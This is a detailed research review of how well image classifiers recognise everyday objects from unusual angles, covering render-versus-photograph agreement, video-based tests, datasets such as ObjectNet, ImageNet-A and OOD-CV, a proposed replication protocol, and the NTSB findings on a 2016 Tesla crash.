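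Some disagreement would occur even with perfect renders, because a hand-held phone never ends up in exactly the simulated position and small shifts can change a label. Photographing every arrangement several times, with the phone lined up afresh each time, would have shown how often two photographs of the same arrangement get the same label. Comparing the 85% agreement with that ceiling would give a better idea of how much of the 15% disagreement is due to the renders.

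Many of the failures may have causes other than pose. On renders in easy poses against a white background, ResNet-18 correctly classified the mug only 13.4% of the time and the bowl only 17.5%. Its errors on the mug in the studio may therefore have had little to do with the angle.

In a separate experiment, done only in simulation, Leclerc and colleagues found that ResNet-18 was less accurate on the mug when its inside was visible. They noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually have coffee in them, so they filled the simulated mug with various mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The prediction stayed the same across all the liquids for only 20.7% of the viewpoints, and "coffee mug" was most likely when the mug held coffee. The model might well misclassify a photograph of an empty mug from above, as it does the render, but the angle would be only part of the reason.

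### Why metal objects agreed less

Agreement tended to be better for objects with simple, non-metallic surfaces, such as the bowl, the mug and the sandal, than for the hammer and the drill. This is probably because bare metal looks different depending on what it reflects, and the reflections move across the surface as the camera or the object moves.

A renderer can imitate this only if the 3D model records how the object's surface reflects light. Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments* that modern graphics engines simulate how light bounces off different materials, and can store an object's colour separately from how metallic and smooth each part of its surface is. Simpler renderers keep most of this information in a single image wrapped around the object. Scanning an object from photographs causes a similar problem. According to Leclerc and colleagues,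 the classic scanning method cannot model how metallic or reflective a surface is, and tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour. A highlight on a hammer head then stays on the same spot of the metal when the simulated hammer turns.

Leclerc and colleagues adjusted the surfaces of their scanned models by hand to reduce such errors. They think more careful adjustment might increase the agreement, but say a more comprehensive study is needed to verify this. If they are right, the 2018 search is more vulnerable to these errors than their own test, because 20 of the search's 30 objects were vehicles, with paint, glass and chrome. Among the four everyday objects, the denim of the jeans is probably easier to render faithfully than the glass of the phone. However, this reasoning extrapolates from a few household objects, with ten renders of each.

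A test without renders provides some separate evidence that material affects recognition. Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025), in *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, photographed ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects from directly above and had eight vision-language models describe them. Qwen 2.5 VL, the best of the eight on the real tools, scored 1.43 on them for similarity to human descriptions, but 0.60 on the plastic objects. Another model described a black plastic wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling. The comparison is loose because only the hammer, the screwdriver and the adjustable wrench appear in both sets. Most of the other plastic objects were nuts and bolts, which may be harder to name from above in any material.

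### Reconstructions made from photographs

Neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which ViewFool uses, and Gaussian splatting both reconstruct a scene from photographs. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as many soft, coloured blobs and can draw it from a new viewpoint in real time. Both methods make it easy to produce matched pairs of photographs and renders. A researcher leaves some photographs out of the reconstruction, renders the same views, and runs the vision model on both versions.

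*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) provides the most informative measurement of this kind. The study reconstructed 111 daytime street scenes from a public driving dataset and compared real camera frames with renders of the same views. Three object detectors trained on real images all did worse on the renders, but by very different amounts. FCOS3D lost more than half of its average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, while BEVFormer lost the least. Most of the loss came from the detectors missing objects or detecting ones that weren't there.

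Average scores cannot show whether a model fails on the same views in photographs and renders. A detector could miss 30% of cars in each without missing the same cars. Lindström and colleagues also measured "detection agreement". They scored the detections in the renders by treating the detections in the real frames as the truth, then swapped the two and averaged the results. A detector that makes the same mistakes in both versions gets a high score. Agreement fell as they included objects farther from the car.

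They also further trained the detectors on a mixture of real and rendered images. This raised average precision on renders by 74.1% for FCOS3D and 45.5% for another detector, PETR, with slight losses on real images. The test renders were unchanged, so the reality gap depends on the model under test as well as on the renderer. An agreement rate measured with ResNet-18 therefore may not hold for other classifiers.

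The main limitation for research on unusual angles is that the test frames lay between frames already used in the reconstruction, which is the easy case. Lindström and colleagues point out that there is usually no real image to compare with when a simulated camera leaves the recorded path. A search for adversarial viewpoints may well select views off that path, because a reconstruction is likely to be worst where it had the fewest photographs, and a bad render can easily cause an error. Checking whether such a failure also occurs in real images requires photographing the object again from that viewpoint.

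More recent work mostly compares whole systems' performance on real and reconstructed scenes. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares the road-perception and planning scores of one driving model, trained on real data, on real and synthetic views. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) tests whether the performance of different robot control programs in simulation correlates strongly with their performance in reality. A strong correlation would help in choosing the best program, but real and simulated results could still differ on many individual pictures. *RenderBench* (2026) pairs real videos with editable 3D copies of the same scenes, but uses them to test programs that turn simple renders into realistic video.

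As of October 2026, no published study seems to have run an image classifier on matched photographs and Gaussian-splatting renders of everyday objects at unusual angles and counted how often the outcomes agree. The closest figure to a measured carry-over rate for such objects is still the 85% from 2021, which was obtained with a classifier that was already old at the time.

A new study would first have to align each render with its photograph. *CADSplat* (2026), which reconstructs objects from a few photographs with the help of design models, shows how a tiny camera error can make a good reconstruction score badly. The error leaves a thin band between the object's outlines in the render and the photograph, and scores that compare pixels drop sharply even if the shape is right. *CADSplat* therefore corrects the camera position slightly before comparing the pictures. The same small shift might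 change a classifier's label, and a researcher could then wrongly blame the renderer.

A robot arm can align photographs with renders more consistently than a person with a phone. *Towards Active Real-to-Twin Inspection* (2026) describes a method for spotting defects in manufactured objects. The system estimates an object's pose by comparing a first photograph with renders of the design model. The arm then moves its camera through a series of positions while a renderer draws the model from the same positions with the same lens settings. Such a setup could photograph a mug or a phone from every view in a planned set, including the views that a classifier gets right.

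## Hand-held video of phones, jeans, street signs and umbrellas

Researchers can test a classifier on real objects with a camera, without any 3D models. Alcorn and colleagues filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella, ran Inception-v3 on the videos and extracted frames that it misclassified. Their supplementary materials show a panel of frames for each object, with the top-1 prediction and its confidence under every frame. The top-left frame in each panel is a canonical view that Inception-v3 labelled correctly, and the other frames are unusual views that it misclassified.

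The test used no renders, so the reality gap cannot explain the errors, and failures of this kind also occur outside computer graphics. They seem easy to find, too. Alcorn and colleagues write that people can get them "by simply taking photos from strange angles of a familiar object", and their figure shows failures for all four objects.

The published account of the test consists of three sentences, a figure with a caption, and a one-sentence remark in the main paper. It shows that the failures exist, but not how common they are or how much the angle contributed to them.

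### Missing details

Alcorn and colleagues do not report how long the videos were, how many frames they contained or how many of those were misclassified, so the failure rate is unknown. They also do not say whether they filmed other objects that produced no failures. The four objects come from the 30 in the render search, where the umbrella, the street sign and the phone were among the four easiest to recognise, so at least they were not picked for being hard.

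The camera's path is unknown too. Somebody may have walked around a still umbrella or turned the umbrella in front of a fixed camera, and the two methods change the light and the background differently. The distance and camera settings are also unknown, as is how the team cut wide video frames down to the square image that Inception-v3 takes. The caption describes the failures as high-confidence but gives no threshold. In the render experiments, the same term meant a confidence of at least 0.7 in some places and at least 0.9 in others.

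Nobody seems to have checked whether people could name the objects in the failing frames. Readers can look at the frames, but the caption names the object and the same panel shows a canonical view. A ribbed disc is much easier to recognise as an umbrella next to a side view of it. Some of the frames may therefore not meet the strict definition of a pose failure.

The video test used only Inception-v3. Alcorn and colleagues checked whether three other models failed on the same rendered poses, but they report no such check for the video frames.

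### How easily a minute of video produces a failure

Suppose somebody films an umbrella for one minute at 30 frames a second, which gives 1,800 frames. Neighbouring frames are nearly the same picture, so if the classifier is wrong on one, it is probably wrong on the next. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes (right or wrong) on successive frames, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further frame, the video carries about as much information as

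$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho} = 1800 \times \frac{0.05}{1.95} \approx 46$$

independent frames when $\rho$ is 0.95. If the classifier's true failure rate is 5%, the chance of at least one failure among 46 independent frames is $1 - 0.95^{46}$, or about 91%. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would therefore very likely supply a frame for the figure.

The 91% is, if anything, too low. It comes from a formula for how precisely a video measures a failure rate, which gives only a rough estimate of the chance of catching a failure. In a simple model where each frame's outcome depends only on the previous frame's, failures at these rates come in runs of about 21 frames, and a new run starts roughly every 14 seconds. A minute of video then has about a 99% chance of containing at least one failing frame.

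Correlation between frames matters more when estimating the failure rate from the video. Treating the 1,800 frames as independent gives a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points around a rate of 5%. With 46 independent frames, the standard error is 3.2 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from almost zero to 11%. Filming at 60 frames a second would hardly help, because the extra frames would resemble their neighbours even more.

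More frames per video don't increase the sample beyond four objects. If only 47% of everyday objects had an easily found failure, four objects drawn at random would all show one about 5% of the time. Failures on all four are therefore weak evidence about everyday objects in general. The evidence is weaker still because the team chose the four objects and may have filmed others that it didn't report.

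### Wrong labels without a strange angle

Image models fail on some video frames even though the angle has hardly changed. In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) took 56,209 frames from YouTube videos and compared each with the five frames before and after it, at 15 frames a second. They trained each of 12 network designs in two ways and measured how often a model that was right on one of these frames was also right on a neighbouring one. More accurate models were also more stable, and all the models became less stable as the time between frames grew.

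Frames that look identical to a person can have quite different pixel values. In pairs 66 milliseconds apart, the most changed pixel value differed by 213 on average, while research on tiny adversarial changes to images typically allows no more than 16. The stability of labels across frames correlated at 0.97 with their stability under small sideways shifts of the picture, so a slight movement of the hand may be enough to change a label.

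The same study, *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019), allows a rough check on the correlation of 0.95. Its most accurate model was right on 88.7% of frames, and its best models lost about 3% accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. If a correct frame had a correct neighbour 97% of the time at that distance, the correlation over 0.3 seconds was $(0.97-0.887)/(1-0.887)$, or about 0.73. That is about 0.97 per frame at 30 frames a second, so a minute of video would be worth roughly 30 independent frames instead of 46. These were ordinary YouTube clips, but somebody who deliberately circles an umbrella changes the picture faster, which probably lowers the correlation.

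Shankar and colleagues criticised Gu and colleagues for not having people review the frames, since a fast pan can change a scene a lot in 0.3 seconds. They built two test sets of their own, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, from existing video collections. From each video they drew one frame at random, then took up to ten frames on either side. Four trained reviewers compared 71,660 pairs of frames. They discarded pairs with significant motion, a significant change of background or blur, or a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, that was visible in only one frame. This left 3,139 starting frames with a median of 20 similar neighbours each.

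They scored each of 45 classifiers first on the starting frames and then on the neighbouring frames it handled worst. The median accuracy drop was 16 percentage points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. These drops are larger than the 3% in the earlier study mainly because the measure is stricter. If a model fails on one of 20 neighbours, the worst-frame measure counts the whole set as a failure, whereas an average would count a 5% failure rate. The 16-point drop is therefore not the share of frames on which the label changes.

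Further checks made some other explanations less likely:

- Human review reduced the drop for one of the best models by only 1.8 points on the first set and 1.1 on the second.
- Training ResNet-50 on pictures with added noise, blur or compression did not make it noticeably more stable.
- Drops were similar in videos with different frame rates, ranging from 12.8 to 16.6 points.
- Removing one type of compressed frame cut the drop from 14.6 to 10.2 points, so compression may play some part. However, only 415 starting frames were left, and a worst-frame measure probably finds fewer errors when it has fewer frames to look through.

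Shankar and colleagues tested Inception-v3, among other models, on YTBB-Robust. It correctly labelled 59.6% of the starting frames, which nobody had chosen for their angle, and 43.8% of the worst neighbouring frames. YouTube scenes are messier than a video of a single umbrella, so Inception-v3 would presumably do better on the umbrella. But a classifier trained on photographs can do much worse on video in general. Gu and colleagues found an average accuracy drop of 27% when they ran ImageNet models on YouTube frames without further training.

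For the four-object test, the relevant comparison is therefore between unusual and usual views in the same video. If Inception-v3 also mislabelled 20% of the frames that showed the umbrella from the side, a wrong label from above would be much weaker evidence that the angle matters. One correct frame of each object from a usual angle can't rule out such an error rate. Isolated errors are also weaker evidence than runs of errors, because if the model mislabels one frame from above but correctly labels the frames just before and after it, the umbrella's angle probably didn't cause the error.

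### Separating the angle from blur, light and background

Moving a hand-held camera to an unusual angle can blur the picture as well as change the view of the object. Suppose a camera films an area 30 cm wide at a phone's distance and drifts sideways at 30 cm a second. With an exposure of 1/60 of a second, the camera moves 5 mm while the shutter is open. When the picture is scaled down to the 299 by 299 pixels that Inception-v3 takes, this smears edges over about five pixels. The blur may not matter much when the phone is face-on and about 75 pixels wide, but it covers more than half the phone's width when the phone is edge-on and only about eight pixels wide. A wrong label in the edge-on frame could come from the angle, the blur or the combination of the two.

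Automatic focus adds to the problem when someone moves in close for a steep view, because the camera may focus on the floor instead of the umbrella's tip. Automatic exposure can also cause trouble when someone films an umbrella from below, because the camera darkens the picture to suit the bright sky and turns the canopy into a silhouette.

Cropping can also cause errors. A common video frame is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and cutting a square from its middle removes 44% of the picture. If the umbrella's handle is near the left edge, the crop removes it from the classifier's input, even though the person filming can see it on the screen. Squeezing the whole frame into a square keeps the handle but makes the umbrella narrower. The background usually changes too as the camera moves, for example from the wall behind a pair of jeans to the floor beneath them.

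Published frames can't show which of these changes caused an error, but a small experiment could. One could film the umbrella from the side and from above in two places, with the camera on a tripod and the umbrella sharp and centred. If the label is right from the side and wrong from above in both places, the angle is the likely cause. If it is wrong from both angles in one place and right from both in the other, the light or the background is a better explanation. Blurring a correctly labelled side view by five pixels would show whether that much blur alone changes the label.

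A larger study of real video found the same mixture of causes. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) used CO3D, a collection of 1.5 million images from videos of about 19,000 objects, filmed by online workers who moved around them. They measured how much a model's internal description of the picture changed between neighbouring views, and called the 3% of views with the largest changes unstable. They then clustered the unstable views into two groups, one mostly of accidental views, in which the camera's position hides the object's shape, and the other mostly of out-of-distribution views.

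| Views | CLIP's accuracy on real video (CO3D) | CLIP's accuracy on renders of household goods |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 78.58% | 40.23% |
| Out-of-distribution | 68.45% | 22.47% |
| Accidental | 48.36% | 0.84% |

CLIP was less accurate on unstable views in both renders and real video, but the drop was much smaller in real video. This may be partly because the surroundings in real scenes help identify the object, and partly because the renders covered 103 often overlapping categories, while the videos covered 50 fairly distinct ones. The real-video figures also don't isolate the effect of angle. Michalkiewicz and colleagues noticed that the accidental group included moments when something briefly hid the object. The out-of-distribution group often contained upside-down objects but also blurry ones, probably because the focus changed as the camera moved.

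They repeated the sorting with nine models and found little agreement about which views were out-of-distribution. On average, only 12% of the views that either of two models placed in this group were placed there by both, compared with 52% for accidental views. The low overlap suggests that strange views that cause problems for Inception-v3 may not do so for other models, although instability is not the same as a wrong label.

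### Collections of turned and hand-held objects

Several video collections show objects from many sides, and Toybox comes closest to isolating the angle. In *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018) used a camera worn like a pair of glasses to film 360 objects, 30 in each of 12 categories such as mugs, spoons, cats and helicopters. In each rotation clip, the wearer turns the object twice around a set axis in about 20 seconds at a roughly constant speed. At 30 frames a second, the object turns about 1.2 degrees per frame, so the time in the clip gives an estimate of the angle. Wang and colleagues defined a canonical view for each category beforehand. A mug, for example, starts upright with its handle to the right.

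Because people hold the objects by hand, Toybox includes views from below, which most turntable collections lack. But the hand always covers part of the object, and the covered part changes as the object turns. The background is always the same off-white wall, but the camera adjusts focus and exposure automatically. The animals and vehicles are toys or scale models, so a classifier that labels a plastic giraffe as a toy has not clearly made an error.

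Wang and colleagues used Toybox mainly to study training. They kept Inception-v3's existing layers, retrained only the last one on Toybox frames, and tested the result on ImageNet photographs of the same 12 categories. With 1,100 training frames per category, the error rate was 60.63% when all the frames showed one object and 21.43% when they showed 30 different objects. Adding views of the same objects helped less. With 12 objects per category, going from one frame per object to 40 reduced the error rate from 33.0% to 24.8%. These results suggest that many views of one object don't make up for a lack of different objects. However, the experiment reverses the usual test for pose failures, since the unusual views are in the training set and the ordinary ones are in the test set.

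Wang and colleagues also recorded the activity of the 2,048 units in the network's last hidden layer while a mug made two full turns. Some units were active throughout, some only while the handle was visible, and others when the handle was directly in front of the mug or behind it. These changes are one plausible reason that turning an object can change its label, because units that contribute to "mug" at one angle contribute nothing at another. But they showed this for only one mug and did not connect the changes in activity to particular errors.

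Researchers still use Toybox. *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play* (2023) used its videos to study learning from handled objects. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) included tests of naming both the object and the kind of movement, such as rotation around a particular axis. Toybox has no category for phones, jeans, street signs or umbrellas, so it can't directly confirm the 2018 results.

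*CORe50* (2017) covers 50 hand-held household objects, each filmed in 11 sessions, three of them outdoors. Each session lasts about 15 seconds, or 300 frames at 20 frames a second. The operator switches hands between sessions, and *CVPR 2020 Continual Learning in Computer Vision Competition* (2020), which used the collection, reports that lighting, background, pose and occlusion also vary. This variety is useful for training a robot that has to keep learning new objects, but it is a drawback for research on viewpoint because a wrong label in an outdoor session could come from any of these four factors. The images are also only 128 by 128 pixels.

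*ORBIT* (2021) contains videos that blind and low-vision people filmed of their own belongings with mobile phones. These videos may be the most realistic evidence of how objects look when nobody arranges a photogenic view. But the objects are often off-centre or blurry as well as at odd angles, so it is hard to tell how much the angle alone contributed to an error.

### No repeat with recent models

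As of October 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the four-object test with a model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest test is in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025), where seven vision-language models tried to identify the objects in 1,036 clips from *ORBIT* and another language model graded their answers. Scores ranged from 52.2% to 69.8% on everyday objects, and from 20.8% to 44.2% on items such as Braille displays.

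Each model got a whole clip, so unlike a classifier that labels single frames, it could recognise a remote control from one good view and ignore the bad ones. Karamolegkou and colleagues also did not break the results down by angle, and they chose open models that are cheap to run. Their results show that naming objects in casual phone video was still hard for such models in early 2025, but not whether a current model would fail on the frames from 2018.

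A repeat would be cheap, and it could measure a failure rate this time. A reasonable protocol would be:

1. Before running any model, choose the canonical view of each object and write down every label that counts as correct. For a phone, this means deciding in advance about "iPod".
2. Film several objects of each kind, for example ten phones and ten umbrellas of different makes.
3. Fix the exposure, focus and colour balance, and use enough light for a short exposure. At 1/500 of a second, the 5 mm smear in the phone example shrinks to 0.6 mm.
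4. Record the camera's position and direction for every frame with a tracking system or a robot arm. Printed markers also work if they stay outside the part of the picture that the model gets.
5. Sample the frames by angle instead of time. Patches of 10 by 10 degrees divide the full sphere of viewing directions into about 410 parts, and each part should supply the same number of frames.
6. Ask people who have seen neither the object nor the video to name it from single frames, without a list of options.
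7. Run at least two models, and publish all the frames with the models' outputs, including the correct ones.

Sampling by angle matters because people film interesting views for longer. Suppose a classifier fails from 5% of directions, and somebody spends 20 seconds of a one-minute video on exactly those directions. A third of the frames would fail, whereas sampling all directions equally would give a failure rate of 5%. Even that rate wouldn't predict how often a real camera's images would be misclassified, because people film a phone from above far more often than from below. Since the protocol records the angles, anyone could recalculate the rate for the angles typical of a camera on a car, on a drone or in a person's hand.

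The uncertainty should be calculated across objects. If failure rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across umbrellas, the average over four umbrellas has a standard error of 10 points, and the average over 40 has one of about three. Ten specimens of each of the four kinds of object, with one frame from each of 410 directions, would give 16,400 frames. Having three people name the object in each frame would require 49,200 judgements. Fewer would be needed if people saw only the frames that a model got wrong and a random sample of those it got right, mixed together so that viewers could not tell which were which.

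## Photograph collections and accident reports

A few people with a camera can film a few dozen objects, but estimating a failure rate for household objects in general requires thousands of photographs from many homes. Some researchers pay people to photograph objects under instructions, and others download photographs and keep only the ones that a model gets wrong. Accident investigators also publish reports, for example on car crashes. Only the photographs taken under instructions can give a failure rate, because the filtered collections exclude the model's successes and the reports cover only accidents.

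### Photographs taken to order

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) commissioned the 50,000 photographs in the *ObjectNet* test set from workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker chose an object they had at home from a list of ten. The list described most objects in a few words without a picture, because a picture of a teapot might have led workers to look for that kind of teapot.

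The worker's phone then showed a box with its faces labelled, for example as the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the box from the object's usual position to the required one. The worker took the object to a specified room and lined it up with the box, which the phone drew over the live camera picture.

Each set of instructions specified one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera viewpoints (from above, at 45 degrees or from the side) and one of 50 object rotations, all chosen at random. Workers could match a rotation to within about 20 degrees. For soft objects such as jeans, they only had to line up the labelled directions, so the shape could vary.

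In total, 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and Barbu and colleagues removed about 48% of them. In 23% of the photographs, the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. Reviewers had instructions to reject a photograph only if it clearly broke the rules, so that the set would not favour easy pictures.

ObjectNet covers 313 classes, with an average of about 160 photographs per class. The classes include cellphones, jeans and umbrellas, but not street signs, because workers needed objects they could pick up at home. ImageNet has matching classes for 113 of the 313.

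The error rate on ObjectNet is a base rate because nobody selected the photographs according to how a model classified them. But it applies to objects in randomly chosen rotations and rooms. Combinations such as an upside-down teapot in a bathroom are rare in everyday life, so a model would probably fail less often on images from ordinary phone use.

*OOWL500* (2021) proposes moving data collection back to the lab and using drones to photograph objects from a set of views. This should give more control over the camera's position than having workers take photographs with their phones, but less variety in the surroundings.

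### How much of the drop comes from rotation

Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers, published from 2012 to 2018, on the 113 shared classes. Their accuracy on ObjectNet was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. ResNet-152, a larger version of ResNet-50, labelled only 29% of the ObjectNet photographs correctly. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between their accuracy on the two datasets stayed large.

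To find out what caused the drop, the team compared ResNet-152's accuracy across rotations, viewpoints and rooms. For each class they ranked the settings from best to worst, then averaged the rankings over all classes. The gap between the best and worst settings was 20 points for rotation and 15 points each for viewpoint and room.

The 20 points measure the difference between the best rotations and the worst, while the overall drop is an average over all rotations, so the 20 points are not rotation's share of the drop. The three gaps also add up to 50 points, more than the whole drop.

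Ranking the settings separately for each class also inflates the gaps, because some settings come out on top by luck. With about 164 photographs per shared class, each room has about 41. If the room made no difference and the model were right 29% of the time everywhere, the accuracy measured for one room would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{41}} \approx 7.1 \text{ points}$$

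The gap between the best and worst of four such rooms would average about 2.06 standard errors, or 15 points, which is as large as the gap Barbu and colleagues found. The same calculation for the three viewpoints gives a gap of about 10 points, compared with the reported 15. Both figures would be somewhat lower in practice, because luck matters less for classes that are very easy or very hard. Each class has only about three photographs per rotation setting, so luck alone could produce a gap far wider than 20 points. The published 20-point gap therefore presumably comes from coarser groups of rotations.

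Barbu and colleagues also argue that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels if one keeps only the better-performing rotations, viewpoints and rooms. This argument has the same weakness, because there are 600 combinations of settings and only about 164 photographs per class. Choosing the settings with the highest accuracy therefore partly means choosing the photographs that happened to be easy.

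However, rotation alone may understate the effect of pose. ObjectNet records the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint separately, although changing either one can bring the same side of a phone into view. An analysis of pose should therefore combine the two and compare usual with unusual views of each object. Based on the published breakdown, rotation alone probably explains less than 20 of the 40 to 45 points, but how much less is unclear.

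### What cropping changes

An ObjectNet photograph of a banana may also show a worktop, a kettle and a stack of plates. In *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), Borji argued that this makes the comparison with ImageNet unfair, since ImageNet photographs mostly show a single object, often close up. He had made the same criticism in the paper's first version, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020). To measure the effect, he drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photographs from the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet and ran classifiers on the contents of the boxes.

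In Borji's tests, accuracy on cropped photographs was about 10 to 15 points higher than the published scores for whole photographs. The two sets of scores came from different code, because the original code was not available to him. When he ran his own code on both versions, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. His scores for whole photographs were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not use test-time augmentation, which combines a model's outputs on several altered copies of a picture. The most visible improvement was for bananas, where accuracy rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

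*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also reports a solid improvement from cropping, with a different group of models.

Cropping removes the clutter and, once the crop is scaled to the classifier's input size, makes the object larger, but it does not rotate the object. The 10 to 15 points that cropping recovers were therefore lost mostly to clutter and small size, and about 25 to 35 points of the original drop remain. Borji estimates that at least 15 points would remain even if cropping added 30 points to the published scores. The remaining drop could come from angle, but also from odd specimens, poor light and hands that cover part of the object. Breaking down accuracy on the cropped photographs by rotation would help separate these causes.

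Some of the remaining errors come from the labels or images rather than the models. Borji found wrong labels, easily confused classes (such as T-shirt, sweater and dress), and many objects that he thought people could recognise only after careful study. Barbu and colleagues give a preliminary estimate of around 95% for human accuracy, based on seven annotators who had to say which objects were present in the scene. The pictures that people consistently got wrong showed either unusual examples of an object or viewpoints that hid too much of it. A strict count of pose failures would leave out pictures of the second kind.

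These ObjectNet scores come from models published up to 2019. They probably understate what models trained on much larger collections can do now, so they are not reliable estimates for a model from 2026.

### Keeping only the failures

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built a test set called ImageNet-A by discarding photographs that a classifier labelled correctly. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where users had already tagged them. Two versions of ResNet-50 then labelled ten different crops of each photograph. The researchers discarded a photograph if either version labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct class a confidence above 15%.

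The team then limited how often the same mistake, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx, could appear in the set. Finally, they picked clear photographs by hand, which left 7,500. The team's graduate students could label these with an estimated accuracy of about 90%.

Hendrycks and colleagues kept about one in a thousand of the dragonfly photographs they downloaded. The ResNet-50 filter reduced the 81,413 photographs to 8,925, and the limit on repeated mistakes reduced those to 1,452. They chose 80 of these, though they write that they could have selected hundreds more with more time.

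The 11% left after the first filter is the closest figure here to a base rate for dragonflies, but it is rough. The remaining photographs may include badly tagged and unrecognisable ones, while the filter removed even photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified in nine crops out of ten.

By construction, the two filtering models fail on every photograph in ImageNet-A. Their 100% error rate is therefore no guide to their base rate.

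The effect on other models is less obvious. Suppose models A and B each mislabel 100 of the same 1,000 photographs, and they share 40 of these failures. A set filtered against A contains only A's 100 failures, so A scores 0% on it and B scores 60%, although the two are equally accurate on the original 1,000. B's error rate of 40% on the set is four times its real rate of 10%, but the set excludes 60 of B's 100 failures because A labelled those photographs correctly. A model can therefore look robust on a filtered set simply because its weaknesses differ from those of the model used as the filter.

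Different classifiers fail on many of the same ImageNet-A photographs. A ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scored only 2.17%, and ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, while ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. DeiT-base, a transformer, scored 28.2%. AlexNet scored 1.77%, almost the same as the retrained ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 is far better on ordinary photographs. This is expected because ImageNet-A was filtered against ResNet-50.

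ImageNet-A also provides little evidence about viewpoint, because its photographs have no labels for angle. Many of the errors that Hendrycks and colleagues describe involve colour, texture or background, such as associating hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. In one example, the label for a swimming alligator changed erratically from frame to frame, and the wrong labels included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

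The 150 web photographs in the 2018 pose study went through a similar filter, with Inception-v3 instead of ResNet-50. A newer model could do well on them without handling unusual angles better in general, because the set leaves out every photograph that Inception-v3 got right, including any that the newer model would get wrong. A fair comparison would use photographs of, say, overturned buses and edge-on phones, chosen before anyone ran a model on them.

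### Photographs sorted by what changed

For *OOD-CV* (2021), Zhao, Yu and colleagues sorted photographs by how they differ from the training set. The collection covers ten kinds of rigid object, with separate tests for changes in shape, pose, texture, surroundings and weather. The team collected 2,632 photographs from the Internet, using search terms such as "car+hotdog" to find cars with an odd shape or texture, and tried to discard any that were unusual in more than one way. Another 10,665 came from the existing PASCAL3D+ collection.

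To record the pose, an annotator chose a similar 3D model and aligned it with the object by marking matching points. At least two other people checked each result. The work took about 15 minutes per photograph.

For the pose test, Zhao and colleagues split the photographs so that no pose appeared in both the training and test sets. The test therefore measures how well classifiers handle poses missing from the training set, some of which may look ordinary to a person. The classifiers also received images cropped to the objects, which reduces the clutter problem that Borji found in ObjectNet.

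| What differs from the training photographs | ResNet-50's accuracy | Accuracy when the pose is also new |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.2% | 73.8% |
| Texture | 76.2% | 61.9% |
| Surroundings | 78.7% | 60.7% |
| Weather | 69.2% | 49.8% |

A new pose alone lowered accuracy by 11.4 points, and new surroundings alone lowered it by 6.5. Together they lowered it by 24.5 points, well above the sum of 17.9. In photographs of everyday objects, an unusual angle often comes with an unusual background, so a test that changes only the angle may understate the failure rate in real scenes. When a test changes both, attributing the whole drop to the angle overstates its effect.

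Training also affected the other changes differently from pose. Zhao and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with AugMix, a method that mixes each training picture with heavily altered copies of itself. This alters the picture's colours and textures but does not show the model another side of the object. Accuracy in new weather rose from 69.2% to 75.2%, while accuracy on new poses stayed almost the same, at 73.3%.

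The 11.4 points may be too low an estimate of the effect of unseen poses. The classifiers had trained on ImageNet before training on OOD-CV, and PASCAL3D+ contains ImageNet photographs. Some of the "new" poses, or even the same pictures, may therefore have appeared in the earlier training.

Sorting photographs by hand also cannot guarantee that only one thing has changed. *CNS-Bench* (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training photographs and found that it did better on generated pictures of bad weather than on OOD-CV's real weather photographs, even as the generated weather grew more severe. The paper takes this as a sign that the real photographs also differ from the training set in other ways, although the generated pictures may have been easier. The pose photographs could have the same problem, for example if people tend to photograph overturned cars after crashes, when the cars are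 also dented. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) addresses one such complication by adding partly hidden objects as a separate category.

### Two road accidents

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S struck the side of a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. At the start of their 2018 study, Alcorn and colleagues write that the car failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, and call this "an unusual view that might be OoD" (out-of-distribution).

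The truck was turning left across the car's lanes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The car was travelling at 74 mph with cruise control and automatic lane-keeping on, and neither its collision warning nor its automatic emergency braking activated.

The NTSB gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It says the system's design contributed by letting the driver disengage for long periods. The statement of probable cause does not mention image recognition or viewpoint, and the NTSB discusses the warning and braking systems under the heading "Factors Not Affecting the Crash".

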